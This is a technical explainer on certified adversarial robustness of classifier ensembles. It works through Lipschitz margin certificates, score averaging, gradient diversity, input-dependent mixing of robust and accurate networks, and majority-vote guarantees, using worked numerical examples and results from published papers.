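# How ensembles of smooth classifiers can change their decisions abruptly, and what this means for adversarial robustness

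## What it means for a classifier to be smooth and for a decision to change sharply

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as an image, one label from a finite list. An ensemble is a classifier that uses a combination rule to turn the outputs of several other classifiers, called its components, into a single label. People build ensembles mostly for accuracy, since several mediocre classifiers together often do better than any one of them. Greater accuracy does not guarantee that the ensemble's label is stable, meaning that it stays the same when the input changes slightly. Stability depends on both the components and the combination rule.

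Stability became a research subject because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, and that a classifier then labels wrongly. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), traces their systematic study to two groups. Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker can evade support vector machines and neural networks by solving a minimisation problem. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". As a partial explanation, they treated the network as a chain of operations and bounded how much each one could amplify a change in its input. The bounds were very large. Such alterations are easy to compute but rarely arise by chance, so a classifier can handle ordinary noise well and still be vulnerable to them.

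Given this explanation, an obvious remedy is to build classifiers whose outputs change slowly with the input. A short calculation shows exactly in what sense this works for a single classifier.

### Scores, labels and margins

Most classifiers compute a score for each class, and the label is the class with the highest score. Take two classes, A and B, and an input that is a single number x. Let the scores be

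score of A = 0.5 + 0.75(x − 0.4)
score of B = 0.5 − 0.75(x − 0.4)

At x = 0.6 the scores are 0.65 and 0.35, so the label is A. The margin is the predicted class's score minus the runner-up's, which is 0.3 here. With two classes, we can use a signed margin, m(x) = score of A − score of B = 1.5(x − 0.4). The label is A where m(x) is positive and B where it is negative.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label changes. Here it is the single point x = 0.4. For an image with thousands of pixel values, it is typically a surface in a space of thousands of dimensions. An input's robust radius is its distance to the nearest input that receives a different label. At x = 0.6, the robust radius is 0.2.

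In one dimension, we can read the robust radius off the formula, but there is no such shortcut for deep networks. According to Brau and colleagues, Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network (a common type whose units output the larger of zero and their input) keeps its label throughout a given neighbourhood. Exact answers are therefore out of reach for networks of interesting size, and most work relies on bounds.

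### The Lipschitz constant and the basic certificate

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest rate at which its output can change per unit of distance moved in the input. If the signed margin has Lipschitz constant L, then for every pair of inputs x and x′

|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them, usually the Euclidean one. In the example L = 1.5.

Suppose the margin at x is m > 0. At any point x′ at distance r from x, the margin is at least m − L·r, which is positive whenever r < m/L. The label stays the same while the margin is positive, so it is constant within distance m/L of x. With m = 0.3 and L = 1.5, the guaranteed radius is 0.3/1.5 = 0.2. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) states the two-class rule in this form. For more classes, it applies the rule against each rival class and keeps the smallest radius.

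*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) used this relation to efficiently compute, for large networks, a lower bound on the size of any perturbation that could change their decisions. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a version for other measures of distance.

Formulas can differ by a factor of √2 because many authors bound the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores rather than that of the margin. The difference between two scores can change up to √2 times as fast as the list, because one score can rise while the other falls, so Brau and colleagues divide the margin by √2 times the constant. In the example, the pair of scores has constant 0.75·√2, about 1.06, and multiplying by √2 gives the margin's constant, 1.5. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, avoids the extra factor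 by bounding the margin directly, with one constant for each rival class.

Every feed-forward network built from standard layers has a finite Lipschitz constant L (the attention layers of transformers are an exception), but after ordinary training its value is unknown and hard to find. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound on L, and therefore a valid but usually very pessimistic certificate. To get useful certificates, researchers constrain each layer from the start so that it cannot increase the distance between inputs, and train the network to produce large margins under that constraint.

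The certified radius depends on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant L, so a small L means little by itself. Dividing every score by ten reduces L from 1.5 to 0.15, but it also reduces the margin from 0.3 to 0.03, so the radius is still 0.2. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about temperature scaling, a common adjustment that divides a network's scores by a constant to make its stated confidence more accurate. The adjustment leaves every certified radius unchanged. Calling a component "smooth" without giving its margin therefore tells us almost nothing about how near its decision boundary is. A large margin also means little without a bound on L.

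### Local bounds and β-smoothness

In the example, the certificate equals the true robust radius because the margin falls at the maximum rate of 1.5 all the way to the boundary, which is the worst case. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves that the bound is tight if only the Lipschitz property is known, meaning that some function with that constant and margin changes its label at the stated distance, although most do not.

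A different classifier has a margin of 0.5x for x up to 1, and beyond that its margin rises with slope 1.5. At x = 0.6 the margin is 0.3 and the Lipschitz constant is 1.5, as before, so the certificate is again 0.2. But the boundary is at x = 0, which is 0.6 away. The steep stretch beyond x = 1 determines L, even though the margin grows in that direction.

A local Lipschitz constant avoids some of this waste by bounding the rate of change only within a ball of radius R around x. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved that the label is constant within a distance of x equal to the smaller of m/L and R, where L is now the constant for the ball. R can be chosen to make this certified distance as large as possible. The distance is capped at R because the local constant doesn't bound the rate of change outside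 the ball. In the example, a ball with R = 0.4 covers the inputs from 0.2 to 1.0, where the slope is 0.5. The ratio m/L is then 0.6, but the cap reduces the certificate to 0.4. Any larger ball includes part of the steep stretch, which reduces the certificate to 0.2. The best local certificate is therefore 0.4, which is twice the global one but less than the true value of 0.6.

Hein and Andriushchenko preferred local Lipschitz constants because an ideal robust classifier would be nearly constant over large regions with sharp transitions in between, and a global Lipschitz constant would reflect only the transitions. In their experiments, the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. Their theorem assumes that the scores are differentiable. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) proves the result assuming only Lipschitz continuity, which extends it to functions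 with kinks, such as the one just described and ReLU networks generally.

Some results on ensembles assume smoothness in a second technical sense. A function is β-smooth if its gradient (the vector of its slopes in each direction) changes by at most β per unit of distance. *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2022) imposes this condition on each class score of each component. The condition bounds curvature and is independent of the Lipschitz constant. A straight line with slope 1,000 is β-smooth with β = 0, although its Lipschitz constant is 1,000. The absolute value of x has Lipschitz constant 1 but is not β-smooth for any β, because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero.

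β lets us derive a local Lipschitz constant from the gradient at one point. If the margin is β-smooth and its gradient at x has length g, then the gradient is no longer than g + βR anywhere within distance R of x. For example, suppose the margin at x is m = 0.3, with g = 0.5 and β = 1. For R = 0.35, the local constant is at most 0.85. The ratio 0.3/0.85 is slightly above 0.35, so the label is constant within distance 0.35 of x. This method is rarely useful for ordinary neural networks. Yang and colleagues note that these networks either are not β-smooth or have only coarse bounds, with β so large that the certified radius is close to zero.

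### Certified robustness and measured robustness

A certificate is a computed claim that the label is constant within a stated distance of an input. A certification method is sound if its certificates are always true. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a method that never issues a certificate is sound. Murray calls such a method vacuous.

A certificate also doesn't show that the label is right. If a classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on nearby inputs. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and that are certified at a given radius. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the best model of Hu and colleagues, trained partly on synthetic images, reaches 92.7% ordinary accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at radius 36/255, about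 0.14. Certified accuracy falls to 55.8% at three times that radius. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so changing one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 steps moves the image a distance of 36/255, as does an equivalent change spread over many pixels. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, they report 57.0% ordinary accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255.

The other way to assess robustness is to attack the classifier by searching the neighbourhood of each test input for a point that receives a different label. A sound certificate gives a lower bound on the robust radius, while a successful attack gives an upper bound because it finds a point beyond the boundary. A failed attack proves nothing about that input, since a better search might have succeeded. Accuracy under attack can therefore only overestimate the share of inputs on which the classifier is both right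 and robust, and certified accuracy can only underestimate it. According to Brau and colleagues, defences have repeatedly looked effective against the attacks of their day and then failed against stronger or merely better-tuned ones.

The gap between the two bounds can be very wide. Chiron and colleagues trained a series of CIFAR-10 networks under different limits on the Lipschitz constant of the scores:

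| Limit on the constant | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy at 36/255 | Accuracy under attack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.14% | 55.89% | 47.45% |
| 128 | 88.55% | 0.77% | 32.76% |

For the network with limit 1, the true robust accuracy at 36/255 is at least 55.89% and at most 63.14%, the share of images the network classifies correctly without any perturbation. For the network with limit 128, the certificates cover only 0.77% of the test images at 36/255, but this doesn't prove that the network is fragile at that radius. AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, searched a much larger neighbourhood and still failed on 32.76% of the test images, though its failure doesn't guarantee that the network is robust on them.

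A sound certification method proves its claims about a mathematical function, which may differ from the function that actually runs. Murray examined a formally verified certifier whose proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. For three ordinary networks he found pairs of inputs that refute its certificates, but only at radii of about two millionths or less, and he found none among the unaltered test images at the usual radii. He then tampered with the network that reads handwritten digits, adding very large constants that cancel in exact arithmetic and so don't change any certificate. The certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3, but for 24 of them a search found an image within that radius that the network labelled differently. Rounding usually matters little in practice, but an ensemble can create a much larger mismatch of the same kind if someone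 proves a certificate for one component and then relies on it for the whole.

### Three kinds of sharp change

There are four common ways to combine components. Averaging adds up the components' scores with fixed weights and returns the class with the highest total. For example, Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) mix the output probabilities of an accurate network and a robust one in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*. Voting returns the label predicted by the most components. Selection returns the label of a single component chosen for each input, for instance the one with the largest margin. A cascade runs the components in a fixed order and returns the label of the first one that has a certificate at that input, or the last component's label if none has.

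Saying that an ensemble of smooth classifiers "changes its decision sharply" can mean that its label jumps, that its score jumps, or that its decision boundary is closer to the input than a component's certificate suggests. Only the last two are specific to ensembles, and the score jump is only when every component's score is continuous.

Every classifier that outputs more than one label has points where the label jumps. In the first example, the margin changes only from 0.0015 at x = 0.401 to −0.0015 at x = 0.399, but the label switches from A to B. Brau and colleagues point out that a Lipschitz function is continuous, so only a constant classifier can itself be Lipschitz, and that "Lipschitz classifier" is shorthand for a classifier whose scores are Lipschitz. Such a jump is not a defect, because the small margin on both sides of the boundary correctly indicates that the boundary is close.

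An ensemble's score can also jump. For an extreme case, let component P have margin +0.4 at every input and component Q have margin −0.4 at every input. Both have Lipschitz constant zero, and neither has a decision boundary. If the combination rule uses P where x is above 0.5 and Q elsewhere, the ensemble's margin jumps from −0.4 to +0.4 at x = 0.5. The ensemble then has no finite Lipschitz constant, so there is no global m/L certificate to compute. Inputs close to the boundary also no longer have small margins. In a classifier with L = 1.5, an input at distance 0.001 from the boundary cannot have a margin above 0.0015, but here the margin is 0.4 in absolute value. A single network can behave in much the same way in practice, and Hein and Andriushchenko describe imperceptible changes that turn one high-confidence answer into another. If that network's scores are continuous, however, they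 must be steep somewhere between the two inputs, whereas neither P nor Q is steep anywhere.

A certificate can be overstated even when the score has no jump. The earlier classifier with margin 1.5(x − 0.4) has a true certificate of 0.2 at x = 0.6. Averaging its score with that of a second component, whose margin is 1.5(x − 0.7), gives an ensemble with margin 1.5(x − 0.55). This margin is continuous and has the same Lipschitz constant as both components, but the ensemble's boundary is at 0.55, only 0.05 from the input. The ensemble's own certificate, 0.075/1.5 = 0.05, is correct. Reporting the first component's 0.2 as the ensemble's radius would overstate it by a factor of four. This mistake is unlikely with an average, because the ensemble's own margin is available, but people have made it with cascades. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*,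 attacked cascades that reused their components' certificates, and in the worst case accuracy fell to 11%, compared with a claimed certified accuracy of 97%.

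## Averaging scores keeps the ensemble smooth

If every component's score is continuous, an average with fixed weights is continuous too, so the ensemble's score cannot jump. A robustness certificate can then be computed from the ensemble's own margin. The certificate's size depends on how large and how steep the components' margins are, and on whether they are steep in the same directions.

### The Lipschitz bound for an average

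Take two classes first. Component i has signed margin mᵢ(x) with Lipschitz constant Lᵢ, and the ensemble gives it a fixed weight wᵢ ≥ 0. The ensemble's margin is M(x) = Σ wᵢmᵢ(x), where Σ stands for the sum over all components. For any two inputs x and x′,

|M(x) − M(x′)| ≤ Σ wᵢ|mᵢ(x) − mᵢ(x′)| ≤ (Σ wᵢLᵢ) · ‖x − x′‖

The left inequality holds because the size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes, and the right one applies the definition of Lᵢ to each component. The ensemble's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most Σ wᵢLᵢ. If the weights add up to 1, this bound is a weighted average of the components' constants, so the ensemble's constant is no larger than the largest Lᵢ.

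The bound sets a minimum distance between inputs that receive confident but contradictory answers. If both components have Lipschitz constant 1.5 and the weights add up to 1, inputs with ensemble margins of +0.4 and −0.4 must be at least 0.8/1.5, or about 0.53, apart. When a rule switched between the constant components P and Q, inputs with these margins could be arbitrarily close together.

Dividing the margin by the bound gives a certified radius R. To compare it with the components' own certificates, define each component's signed radius as ρᵢ = mᵢ/Lᵢ, which is negative if the component disagrees with the ensemble's label. Then

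R = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢLᵢ = Σ (wᵢLᵢ)ρᵢ / Σ wᵢLᵢ

This is an average of the signed radii in which component i has weight wᵢLᵢ. An average never exceeds its largest entry, so with two classes this certificate alone can't be larger than the best component's. At x = 0.6, the two components with margins 1.5(x − 0.4) and 1.5(x − 0.7) have signed radii 0.2 and −0.1, which average to the 0.05 found before.

Because the weights include the factor Lᵢ, the scale of each component's scores affects the average. Multiplying the second component's scores by ten leaves its boundary at 0.7 and its signed radius at −0.1, but raises its constant to 15. The average becomes (0.3 − 1.5)/16.5, about −0.07, so the ensemble now gives x the other label. The rescaling that Chiron and colleagues discuss doesn't change a single classifier's certificates, but it does change each component's weight in an average.

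With more than two classes, the argument applies to each rival class separately, and the ensemble's certified radius can exceed that of its best component. Suppose one component scores classes A, B and C at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and another scores them at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Each has a margin of 0.1, the first over B and the second over C. The average scores are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, a margin of 0.25 over both rivals. If every pairwise margin has Lipschitz constant 1, both components have certified radius 0.1 and the ensemble has 0.25. The radius grows because the components disagree about the runner-up. *Dynamic Optimizations of LLM Ensembles with Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) appeals to this effect when it argues that summing the scores of diverse models weakens the incorrect classes. It concludes only that pairing a fragile model with another is more robust than using the fragile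 model alone, which compares the pair with its weaker member.

### Gradients that partly cancel

The bound Σ wᵢLᵢ is for the worst case, in which all components lose margin fastest in the same direction. Otherwise, the ensemble is flatter than the bound implies.

Suppose two components have margins 0.5 + u and 0.5 + v, where u and v measure displacement from an input along two perpendicular directions. Each component has Lipschitz constant 1 and a boundary 0.5 away from the input. Their plain average is 0.5 + (u + v)/2, whose gradient has length √(¼ + ¼), about 0.71. The ensemble's boundary is therefore 0.5/0.71, or about 0.71, away, which is farther than either component's. At the point where the first component reaches its boundary, u = −0.5 and v = 0, the second still has a margin of 0.5, so the average is 0.25. More generally, if the two gradients form an angle θ, the ensemble's boundary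 is 0.5/cos(θ/2) away, which is 0.58 at 60 degrees and 1.00 at 120 degrees. If the gradients are exactly opposite, they cancel and the average has no boundary.

This gain depends on the distance measure. Suppose an attacker may change every coordinate by up to 0.5, as in the common test that limits the change to each pixel. Setting u = v = −0.5 then brings both margins to zero, so averaging gains nothing. Under this measure, gradients cancel only if they have opposite signs in the same coordinate.

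Suppose n linear components have equal margins and mutually perpendicular gradients of equal length. In the Euclidean case, the gradient of their average is √n times shorter than each component's, so the radius is √n times larger. Adam and Speciel (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, expect independently trained networks to have roughly perpendicular gradients. One reason to doubt this is that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. If the two gradients were perpendicular, a step along one would leave the other network's margin unchanged, to a first approximation.

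The measured gains are also small. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues certified 21.9% of test images at radius 1.5 for a single network and 24.2% for a plain average of three. If averaging had increased every radius by a factor of √3, the ensemble's percentage at radius 1.5 would equal the single network's at about 0.87, which is between 34.8% and 45.7%. The comparison is rough because Yang and colleagues certified both classifiers by adding noise to the input, but 24.2% is well below that range.

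### What Theorem 1 proves about diverse gradients

Real classifiers aren't linear, so the gradient at one input only approximates how the margin changes nearby. Yang and colleagues use β-smoothness to bound the error of that approximation. Let x be an input that the ensemble labels correctly, and let every class score of every component be β-smooth. For a given rival class, M is the weighted sum of the components' margins at x, G is the length of the weighted sum of the margins' gradients, and W is the sum of the weights. Theorem 1 has two parts:

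- Sufficient condition: if G ≤ M/r − βrW for every rival class, the label is constant within distance r of x.
- Necessary condition: if the label is constant within distance r of x, then G ≤ M/r + βrW for every rival class.

The proof extends the calculation for a single margin. A margin is the difference of two β-smooth scores, so its gradient changes by at most 2β per unit of distance. At distance r, the linear approximation at x is therefore off by at most βr² for each margin and βr²W for the weighted sum. The lowest value of the approximate sum within distance r is M − rG. If this is non-negative after subtracting the maximum error, no rival can overtake within that distance. If it is negative even after adding the maximum error, a rival has overtaken at the point a distance r directly downhill from x. Dividing by r gives the two inequalities.

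Consider two components with weight 1 each, margins of 0.5, gradients of length 1 and β = 0.2, and ask about r = 0.5. Yang and colleagues state the theorem for probabilities, but the proof needs only smoothness, so these can be scores on any scale. Here M = 1 and W = 2. The sufficient bound is 1/0.5 − 0.2 · 0.5 · 2 = 1.8, and the necessary bound is 2.2. For a single component the corresponding bounds are 0.9 and 1.1. Its gradient has length 1, so neither component passes its own test, though neither is shown to fail. Solving the inequalities for r also gives the largest radius that the theorem guarantees and an upper limit on the true one:

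| Classifier | Length of the (summed) gradient | Result at r = 0.5 | Guaranteed radius | Upper limit on the robust radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One component | 1.00 | undecided | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Ensemble, parallel gradients | 2.00 | undecided | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Ensemble, perpendicular gradients | 1.41 | certified | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Ensemble, opposite gradients | 0.00 | certified | 1.58 | none |

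Averaging does not improve the guaranteed radius when the two components' gradients are parallel. When the gradients are perpendicular, the ensemble's guaranteed radius is larger than the maximum possible for either component, so the ensemble is provably more robust than both. Any angle above about 52 degrees is enough to certify the ensemble at a radius of 0.5.

The theorem's two inequalities coincide only when β = 0, meaning every component is linear. Otherwise a gap of 2βrW separates them, and the theorem doesn't settle the cases inside it. The gap is 0.4 in the example and widens as r grows. Yang and colleagues therefore claim more than they prove when they call diverse gradients and large margins "sufficient and necessary conditions" for high certified robustness. The ensemble must also pass the test against every rival class, so the hardest one determines the result, but the paper's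 discussion of β uses the easiest, apparently by mistake.

Even where the inequalities determine whether the ensemble is robust, they limit the length of the summed gradient relative to the summed margin, and diversity is only one way to keep that length small. With the margins, β and r of the example, two parallel gradients of length 0.8 have a sum of length 1.6, which is short enough to certify the ensemble without any diversity. Two perpendicular gradients of length 2 have a sum of length 2.83, which exceeds the necessary bound of 2.2, so the label certainly changes within a distance of 0.5 despite the diversity. Large margins aren't strictly necessary either, since margins of 0.06 are enough when the gradients are opposite and equal in length. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that shorter gradients would also help, but they emphasise diversity because flattening every component limits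 what it can represent. Their diversity-regularized training penalises the length of the summed gradient, so it rewards both diversity and shorter gradients.

Adam and Speciel give a similar caution about their gradient diversity rating, which considers only the directions of the gradients. The rating is the share of all directions in which every component's score for the correct class falls at once. It is 1/2 for a single network or for identical copies of one, 1/4 for two networks with perpendicular gradients, and 0 for two with opposite gradients. Lower is meant to be better, but they say they would not be surprised if three copies of one robustly trained network, with a rating of 1/2, beat three ordinary networks with a rating of about 1/8. They also describe an ensemble with one component per class, each of which always returns its own class. This ensemble is useless, yet it gets the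 best possible rating, 0, because all its gradients are zero. The rating ignores the lengths of the gradients and the sizes of the margins, both of which enter Theorem 1.

### Whether the ensemble beats its components, and how to choose the weights

From Theorem 1, Yang and colleagues derive a comparison between an ensemble and its components. Suppose two components both keep their label within distance r of x, and their gradients form an angle of at least θ. If β is close to zero, the ensemble keeps its label within about

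R = r / √(1 − C(1 − cos θ))

where C depends on how evenly the weighted margins are balanced and is at most 1/2. For perpendicular gradients and balanced margins, R is about 1.41r, as in the linear example. The paper's abstract describes the result as showing that an ensemble can always be more robust than a single component under mild conditions. However, r is a radius that both components share, so it cannot exceed the weaker one's. The result doesn't show that the ensemble beats the stronger component.

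Two linear components with perpendicular gradients of length 1 illustrate the difference. Their margins, and therefore their robust radii, are 0.2 and 1, so the shared r is 0.2. With equal weights, the ensemble's radius is 1.2/√2, or about 0.85, which is far above the weaker component's radius and below the stronger one's.

The weights that Yang and colleagues recommend for two classes do worse here. They maximise R by making the weighted margins equal, so each component's weight is proportional to the other's margin. The component with margin 0.2 then gets five times the weight of the other, and the ensemble's radius falls to 0.39. These weights are optimal for the guarantee, which allows each gradient to be as steep as the shared radius permits, but not for components whose actual gradients are known. In the example, the best weights give the stronger component five times the weight of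 the other and produce a radius of 1.02, only 2% more than that component has alone.

In an earlier paper, *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh (2019) chose the weights numerically for networks already trained to be certifiable. For each training image and rival class, they computed a lower bound on every network's margin that holds for all permitted changes to the image. The bound has the form c − ε‖L‖, where c is the margin available, ε is the permitted change per pixel and L is a vector that takes the place of the gradient. To put the networks on a common scale, they divided each network's bound by its average c. Then they adjusted one weight at a time to reduce a penalty on small ensemble margins, rescaling the other weights to keep the total at 1. They hoped that well-chosen weights would make some of the noise in the vectors L cancel.

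With twelve networks for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, certified accuracy at ε = 0.3 rose from 61.4% with equal weights to 63.4% with optimised ones. On CIFAR-10, the gain was about two percentage points at ε = 2/255 and 0.2 at 8/255. A second experiment used five networks of the same design, each trained on a random 80% of the pixels:

| Certified accuracy | Best single network | Equal weights | Optimised weights |
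|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 57.0% | 56.1% | 57.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 45.3% | 46.4% | 46.4% |

On MNIST, the plain average did worse than its best component, and optimising the weights barely made up the difference. On CIFAR-10, both averages beat the best component, but this doesn't prove that gradients cancelled, because different networks may be strongest on different images.

Before optimising, Zhang and colleagues also discarded the training images for which every network had a negative bound, on the grounds that no ensemble could help them. This works against the method's own idea, because cancellation can help such images, as the perpendicular gradients did in the worked case. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, they discarded 14% of the training set.

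### Mixing a robust classifier with an accurate one

All the bounds so far need every component to be smooth. Bai and colleagues average the class probabilities of two networks, a robust one with weight α and an accurate one with weight 1 − α, and assume nothing about the smoothness of the accurate one. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the accurate network's margin for any class over any other lies between −1 and 1, and they use this range instead of a limit on how fast the network's output changes.

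Suppose the robust network predicts class y, with a probability margin of at least μ over every rival throughout a ball around the input. Anywhere in the ball, the mixture's margin for y is at least αμ − (1 − α), even if the accurate network puts all its probability on a rival. This is non-negative whenever

μ ≥ (1 − α)/α

The required margin is 0.11 for α = 0.9, 0.25 for α = 0.8 and 0.67 for α = 0.6. At α = 0.5 it reaches 1, the largest possible probability margin, and no guarantee is possible for smaller α. Bai and colleagues show that the condition cannot be weakened without assuming something about the accurate network. They mix probabilities because raw scores have no upper limit, so a fragile network with large enough scores could override the robust one at any fixed weight.

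The mixture has a certified radius of (μ − (1 − α)/α)/L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the robust network's probability margin and μ now denotes that margin at the input itself. Bai and colleagues use the sum of the two class probabilities' Lipschitz constants instead of L. With μ = 0.65, L = 1 and α = 0.8, the radius is 0.4, compared with 0.65 for the robust network alone. A local Lipschitz constant also works, but only within the ball where it is valid.

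The mixture's label is stable in this ball, but its score need not be smooth. At α = 0.8, the accurate network can change the mixture's margin by up to 0.4 over an arbitrarily short distance. The label stays the same because the robust network's margin is large enough to determine it whatever the accurate network outputs.

The scheme is useful only if the robust network has large margins where it is right and small ones where it is wrong. This was the case in one CIFAR-10 experiment, where the robust network correctly classified 83.5% of unaltered images and 40.8% under AutoAttack, which could change each colour value by up to 8/255. Its margin averaged 0.77 on the attacked images it still got right, but only 0.43 on the unaltered images it got wrong. The accurate network's margin averaged 0.98 on the unaltered images it got right. The accurate network can therefore correct some of the robust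 network's mistakes without undoing most of its correct answers under attack. These margins are estimates, since an attack may not find the point in the ball where the margin is smallest.

The accurate network can overturn the robust network's decision, right or wrong, only where the robust network's margin is below (1 − α)/α. At α = 0.8, it can't correct mistakes with margins above 0.25, and the robust network's average margin on its mistakes is larger than that. Lowering α raises the threshold, so the accurate network can correct more mistakes but can also overturn more correct answers.

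### When the weight depends on the input

The best α differs between inputs. The accurate network is more reliable on unaltered images. It is also more reliable on images altered to fool the robust network, because those alterations do little harm to the accurate one. The robust network is more reliable on images altered to fool the accurate network. Bai and colleagues therefore train a third network to compute α from the input.

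They prove that some function α(x) makes the mixture right wherever either component is right, provided that the perturbation balls around differently labelled images don't overlap. The function in the proof equals 0 where the accurate network is correct and 1 everywhere else. This function chooses one component for each input, and computing it requires the correct label, so the theorem shows that a good α exists but not how to find it.

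Once α varies, the Lipschitz bound for averages no longer holds. With m_g and m_h for the margins of the accurate and the robust network, the change in the mixture's margin between x and x′ is exactly

(1 − α(x))·(m_g(x) − m_g(x′)) + α(x)·(m_h(x) − m_h(x′)) + (α(x) − α(x′))·(m_h(x′) − m_g(x′))

The bound for fixed weights controls the first two terms. The third is new, and it is large where α changes quickly and the components disagree. For example, the constant components from before have margins −0.4 and +0.4. If α rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a stretch of length 0.01, the mixture's margin rises from −0.4 to +0.4 over the same stretch. Its slope there is 80, although both components have slope zero. Shortening the stretch brings this rise arbitrarily close to the jump of a rule that selects one component.

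An attacker can exploit this term by altering the input so that α falls and the accurate but fragile network takes over. Bai and colleagues point out that a lower limit on α restores the certificate. The required margin (1 − α)/α shrinks as α grows, so if α never falls below 0.8, a robust-network margin of 0.25 throughout the ball is enough, however α varies there. But the accurate network then never gets more than a fifth of the weight.

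To test mixtures with a learned α, they ran AutoAttack and also a version that deliberately pushes α down:

| Data set and classifier | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | AutoAttack that also lowers α |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust network alone | 84.92% | 53.09% | not applicable |
| CIFAR-10, mixture | 91.51% | 42.78% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, robust network alone | 69.17% | 36.98% | not applicable |
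| CIFAR-100, mixture | 80.90% | 32.94% | 32.80% |

On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in a hundred classes, the mixture gained nearly 12 points of ordinary accuracy and lost about 4 points under attack, while on CIFAR-10 it gained fewer than 7 and lost more than 10. The network that computes α in these mixtures was trained partly on images produced by components of AutoAttack. When the training attacks did not take this network into account, the CIFAR-100 mixture reached 83.99% on unaltered images but only 23.78% under the attack that lowers α, far below the robust network alone. The resistance of the learned α thus depended heavily on which attacks were used in training. A fixed weight or a lower limit on α avoids this dependence.

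## Voting on labels and the votes that decide

An ensemble that votes counts only each component's predicted label, so a component that barely prefers class A has as much influence as one that prefers it by a large margin. Multiplying a component's positive scores by ten can change an average but not a vote. Voting discards information about how near each component is to its boundary, but it allows a guarantee that requires no Lipschitz constant or access to the components' internals.

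### The label-only lemma

Let h₁(x), …, h_N(x) be the labels that N components give to input x, and let the combination rule G use this list and nothing else. The ensemble's label is then

F(x) = G(h₁(x), …, h_N(x))

The lemma states that F(x) and F(x′) can differ only if at least one component gives x and x′ different labels. To prove it, suppose that each component gives x and x′ the same label. Then G receives the same list of labels for both inputs, so it returns the same label for both.

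Therefore, if every component's label is constant on a ball, the ensemble's label is constant there too, and the ensemble's robust radius is at least the smallest of the components' robust radii. Voting also can't create a decision boundary where no component has one, but selection can. With the constant components P and Q, any rule that uses only their labels returns the same answer everywhere, while the rule that used P above 0.5 and Q elsewhere had a boundary at 0.5. The lemma doesn't cover that selection rule, because the rule depends on x as well as on the labels.

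*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) proves an equivalent result, that a chain of two deterministic models is at least as robust as its first model. A voting ensemble is such a chain if we treat the list of labels as the first model's output. The argument doesn't depend on how we measure distance, so it holds for any set of permitted changes, including changes to text.

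The guarantee holds only if the ensemble's label depends only on its components' labels. The ensemble must therefore break ties by a fixed rule, such as choosing the class that comes first in the list. If it breaks ties by comparing scores or tossing a coin, its label can change even when no component's label does. Cascades fail because they also use whether each component has a certificate, which can vary with the input.

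The vote count is a poor guide to an input's distance from the decision boundary. An ensemble of five copies of the earlier classifier, with margin 1.5(x − 0.4), votes 5–0 for A at x = 0.401 and 5–0 for B at x = 0.399. Each copy's margin has a magnitude of only 0.0015 at both inputs, but the vote counts only its sign. If the share of votes is read as confidence, complete confidence in A becomes complete confidence in B over a distance of 0.002.

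### How many votes must change

The smallest radius among all the components is usually too cautious, because one changed vote rarely changes the result. Suppose there are two classes, N is odd, and v components vote for the winner. The winner loses its majority when it has (N − 1)/2 votes or fewer, so at least

k = v − (N − 1)/2

of its voters must change their labels at the same input. Changes among the loser's voters can only help the winner.

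At any distance below the k-th smallest robust radius among the winner's voters, at most k − 1 of these voters can have changed their votes. The ensemble's robust radius is therefore at least that k-th smallest radius. Certified radii can replace the true ones, and each component can have its own certification method.

For example, suppose four of five components vote for A, with radii 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. Then k = 4 − 2 = 2, and the ensemble's label is constant within a radius of 0.3. If the component with radius 0.9 voted for B instead, the vote would be 3–2, k would be 1, and the certificate would shrink to 0.1. A vote is deciding if changing it alone would change the ensemble's label. All three votes for A are deciding in the 3–2 vote, but none of the votes are in the 4–1 vote. Where the components' boundaries don't coincide, the ensemble's boundary follows a component's boundary exactly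 where the other votes are evenly split.

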